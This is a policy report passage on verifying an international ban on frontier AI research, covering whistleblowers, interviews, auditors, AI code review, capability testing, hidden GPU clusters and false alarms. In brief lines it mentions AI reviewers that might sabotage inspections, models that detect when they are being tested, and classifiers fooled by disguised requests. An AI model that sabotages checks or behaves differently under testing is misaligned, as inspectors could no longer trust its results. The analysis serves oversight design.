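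Whistleblowers can supply evidence for any of the four tests, but they are especially useful for a purpose test because they may know what their managers plan to do. Article X of the MIRI draft protects them from retaliation, cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation, and offers asylum to them and their families. Scher would add financial rewards, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see such rewards as paying citizens to betray their own country.

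Large projects have many potential informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. The paper suggests letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told inspectors and meet inspectors regularly in person. An engineer could then notice that a training run she had worked on was missing from her employer's declaration.

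A large staff does not guarantee a leak, however. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it for years but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because a state could use a small, carefully vetted team. AI researchers might be more willing to talk than Soviet biologists were if they feared that the project could kill them too.

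Interviews can expose people even when they do not intend to reveal anything. Inspectors would ask researchers what they had worked on since the ban began and compare their accounts with one another and with company records. The answers would mainly help inspectors judge the purpose of the work. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

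The MIRI draft lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This is reasonable protection for an innocent scientist but a serious weakness if the state itself runs the secret project. In January 2003, when UN weapons inspectors asked Iraqi scientists for private interviews, the scientists at first insisted on having an Iraqi official present, which added to the false impression that Iraq was hiding weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends neutral settings and guarantees of safety, which would help with both problems. It estimates that interviews and whistleblower programmes could each be ready in less than a year.

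Lie detectors would not solve the problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He would still treat a weak signal as a reason to investigate further.

### Checks inside known companies

Resident auditors would work full-time inside companies that could easily return to forbidden research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors could attend planning meetings to gather evidence for a purpose test, and watch engineers work to apply a list of prohibited activities. But a reactor does much the same thing every day, while an AI company constantly changes its code, so a few auditors could follow only a small part of the work. The MIRI draft would also have the United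 States and China supply the auditors. OpenAI would have to admit Chinese officials, and DeepSeek American ones, who might learn the companies' trade secrets and security weaknesses.

Code review by AI would cover far more material and expose less of it. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and tell inspectors only what bore on compliance, such as that a program contained a new training algorithm. This suits a list of prohibited methods, because the reviewer only has to recognise a type of method, not guess anyone's intent. It would be less help in deciding whether an improvement was "significant" under Article VIII. Scher sees two main difficulties. Inspectors would have to confirm that all the code went through the review, and the reviewing system would have to be competent, hard to trick and not inclined to sabotage the inspection.

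Pre-registration would require high-risk organisations and researchers to submit their plans before starting work. A team that wants to test a new way of ordering training data, for example, would describe the method and the largest run it expects to need, and reviewers would decide whether to allow the project. This would serve an effects test, because the reviewers would have to forecast the result. It would also help with a purpose test, because investigators could compare the written plan with what the team later did.

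The main benefit of registration is that innocent researchers would know whether their work was allowed. If a registered project turned out to be restricted, the reviewers would have made the mistake. A team that had never registered could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. American universities already review research on human subjects in advance, though Scher thinks automated reviews of AI projects could be much faster. However, the register would also list the field's most promising ideas, which spies would want to steal.

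Inspectors can test a finished model for capabilities that its declared training doesn't explain. Suppose a developer reports training a model with 10²³ FLOP using approved methods, but the model scores about as well as others trained with 10²⁴. The developer may have used a secret algorithm, better data or more computation than it declared. Inspectors can spot the discrepancy without reading researchers' messages, so the check intrudes little on them and suits an effects test.

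A high score on a capability test cannot prove a violation. A model's abilities are hard to predict, so only a large gap between expected and actual scores would stand out. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes their scores less trustworthy. Inspectors also need access to the model, which a covert project would not give them. Scher therefore treats a surprising score only as a reason to investigate.

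### Clusters too small to find

Experiments on a few chips are the hardest violations to detect. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power use | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
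| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice. Their estimate relies on one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues were more optimistic and expected sites of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find.

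At a kilowatt per chip, eight H100s draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Physical searches would therefore be nearly useless for finding small experiments, and inspectors would have to rely on people, documents and finished models. They would have a better chance of catching a violator who tried to scale up. Checking training code against the MIRI draft's whitelist would make it hard for a covert group to test a discovery on the world's largest clusters, though the group could still use its own hidden chips.

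Many of the 28 mechanisms are also not ready. Whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements of compliance could start soon. Checks on what chips are being used for need much more research, and users can fool AI models that recognise forbidden requests by disguising what they ask for.

Scher's guess that only 1 to 10 per cent of frontier research would continue under a ban is not very reassuring. He calls it informal and speculative, and it assumes that most people obey the law, investors withdraw, and violators expect to be caught. If the 5,000 staff at leading companies did all the research, 1 to 10 per cent would equal the work of 50 to 500 people. A government's criminal law would also not deter its own secret project.

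### Why most alarms would be false

Forbidden research would be rare if the ban worked, which would make it hard to identify the few people doing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50,000 researchers have relevant skills and 20 of them are secretly breaking the rules. An automated screen examines their jobs, purchases and messages, and flags 90 per cent of the violators and 2 per cent of everyone else.

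The screen catches 18 of the 20 violators. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 49,980 researchers, or about 1,000 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a violator is:

18 / (18 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8 per cent

Even with a screen far more accurate than any that exists for this purpose, about one in 57 flagged people would be guilty. If an inspector needed two weeks to clear each person, the work would occupy about 44 inspectors for a year. Inspectors could not search all their premises under the MIRI draft, which allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country and requires American and Chinese consent for each one.

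With 500 violators, the screen would flag 450 of them and 990 innocent people, so nearly a third of its alarms would be correct. That share would fall if the ban worked better and there were fewer violators.

A second screen would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 16 violators and 20 innocent people flagged. In practice the mistakes would overlap. Someone who has left an AI company, owns several graphics cards and writes about training methods would look suspicious to almost any screen, but might only be a hobbyist.

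This is a serious problem for a purpose test because much of the evidence has an innocent explanation. A government accused under the Foster criteria has lawyers and diplomats to explain its conduct, but here about a thousand individuals would have to explain theirs. Courts should therefore never treat a flag as evidence of purpose. Inspectors would do better to start with a physical fact, such as an undeclared cluster, and then ask about purpose. If they found 200 owners of undeclared clusters, ten of them violators, the same screen would flag nine violators and about four innocent owners.

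The order of investigation also matters for privacy. To flag 18 violators, the screen has to go through the messages of nearly 50,000 people who have done nothing wrong. Scher warns that such powers could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government could, for example, search a dissident scientist's home on the pretext that an algorithm had flagged her. Whistleblower programmes and tests of finished models carry much less of this risk. Where inspectors need to read messages, they could cover only work devices at declared organisations, have software do the reading, and show a person only the flagged passages. Monitoring AI agents would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, as Scher points out, and agents may soon be doing much of the research.

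### How far the IAEA could check weapon-related research

The IAEA faced a similar task in Iran under Section T. According to Blanc, the agency believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of this work, a figure that assumed it could use the Additional Protocol, which widens its normal inspection rights. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* states that countries accepting the protocol must give inspectors information about research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and access to it, even when the research involves no nuclear material. By May 2023, 135 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified an Additional Protocol.

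Blanc's figure of 90 to 95 per cent describes how much of the work the agency thought its legal powers allowed, not the share of violations it would catch. Inspectors with the right to enter a laboratory may still fail to recognise a bomb simulation there. The figure also depended on Iran's cooperation, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 2024).

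Critics already thought the powers were inadequate in 2017. David Albright, who later co-wrote the allegation about Iranian computer models, and the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen wanted Iran to describe relevant equipment in writing and accept regular visits. Mosaic's *Unless Iran Allows Inspectors into Its Military Sites* (2017) quotes their argument that verification should rest on routine monitoring and "not be based on alleging violations". A commentary in War on the Rocks argued in reply that this would require inspectors to prove a negative, and that the real aim was to provoke a crisis over access to military sites.

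Both sides made reasonable arguments that also apply to AI. No inspector could prove that nobody in a country of a billion people was testing a training algorithm at home. Routine visits to declared companies would still be worthwhile, because they don't imply an accusation and would give inspectors a record of normal work that makes unusual activity easier to notice. They would also avoid most of the false alarms that come from screening individuals.

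The wording of Section T caused part of the trouble. According to Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, Amano, the IAEA's head, complained that other parts of the deal committed Iran to submit declarations or ensure access, but that he saw no such commitment in Section T. Article IX of the MIRI draft has a similar gap. It says checks on research "could include" interviews, employment monitoring and auditors, but it commits governments only to help carry out whatever the technical body develops. The treaty should instead oblige high-risk organisations to declare their projects and admit auditors. If a company refused, inspectors could then establish a breach without proving what its researchers intended.
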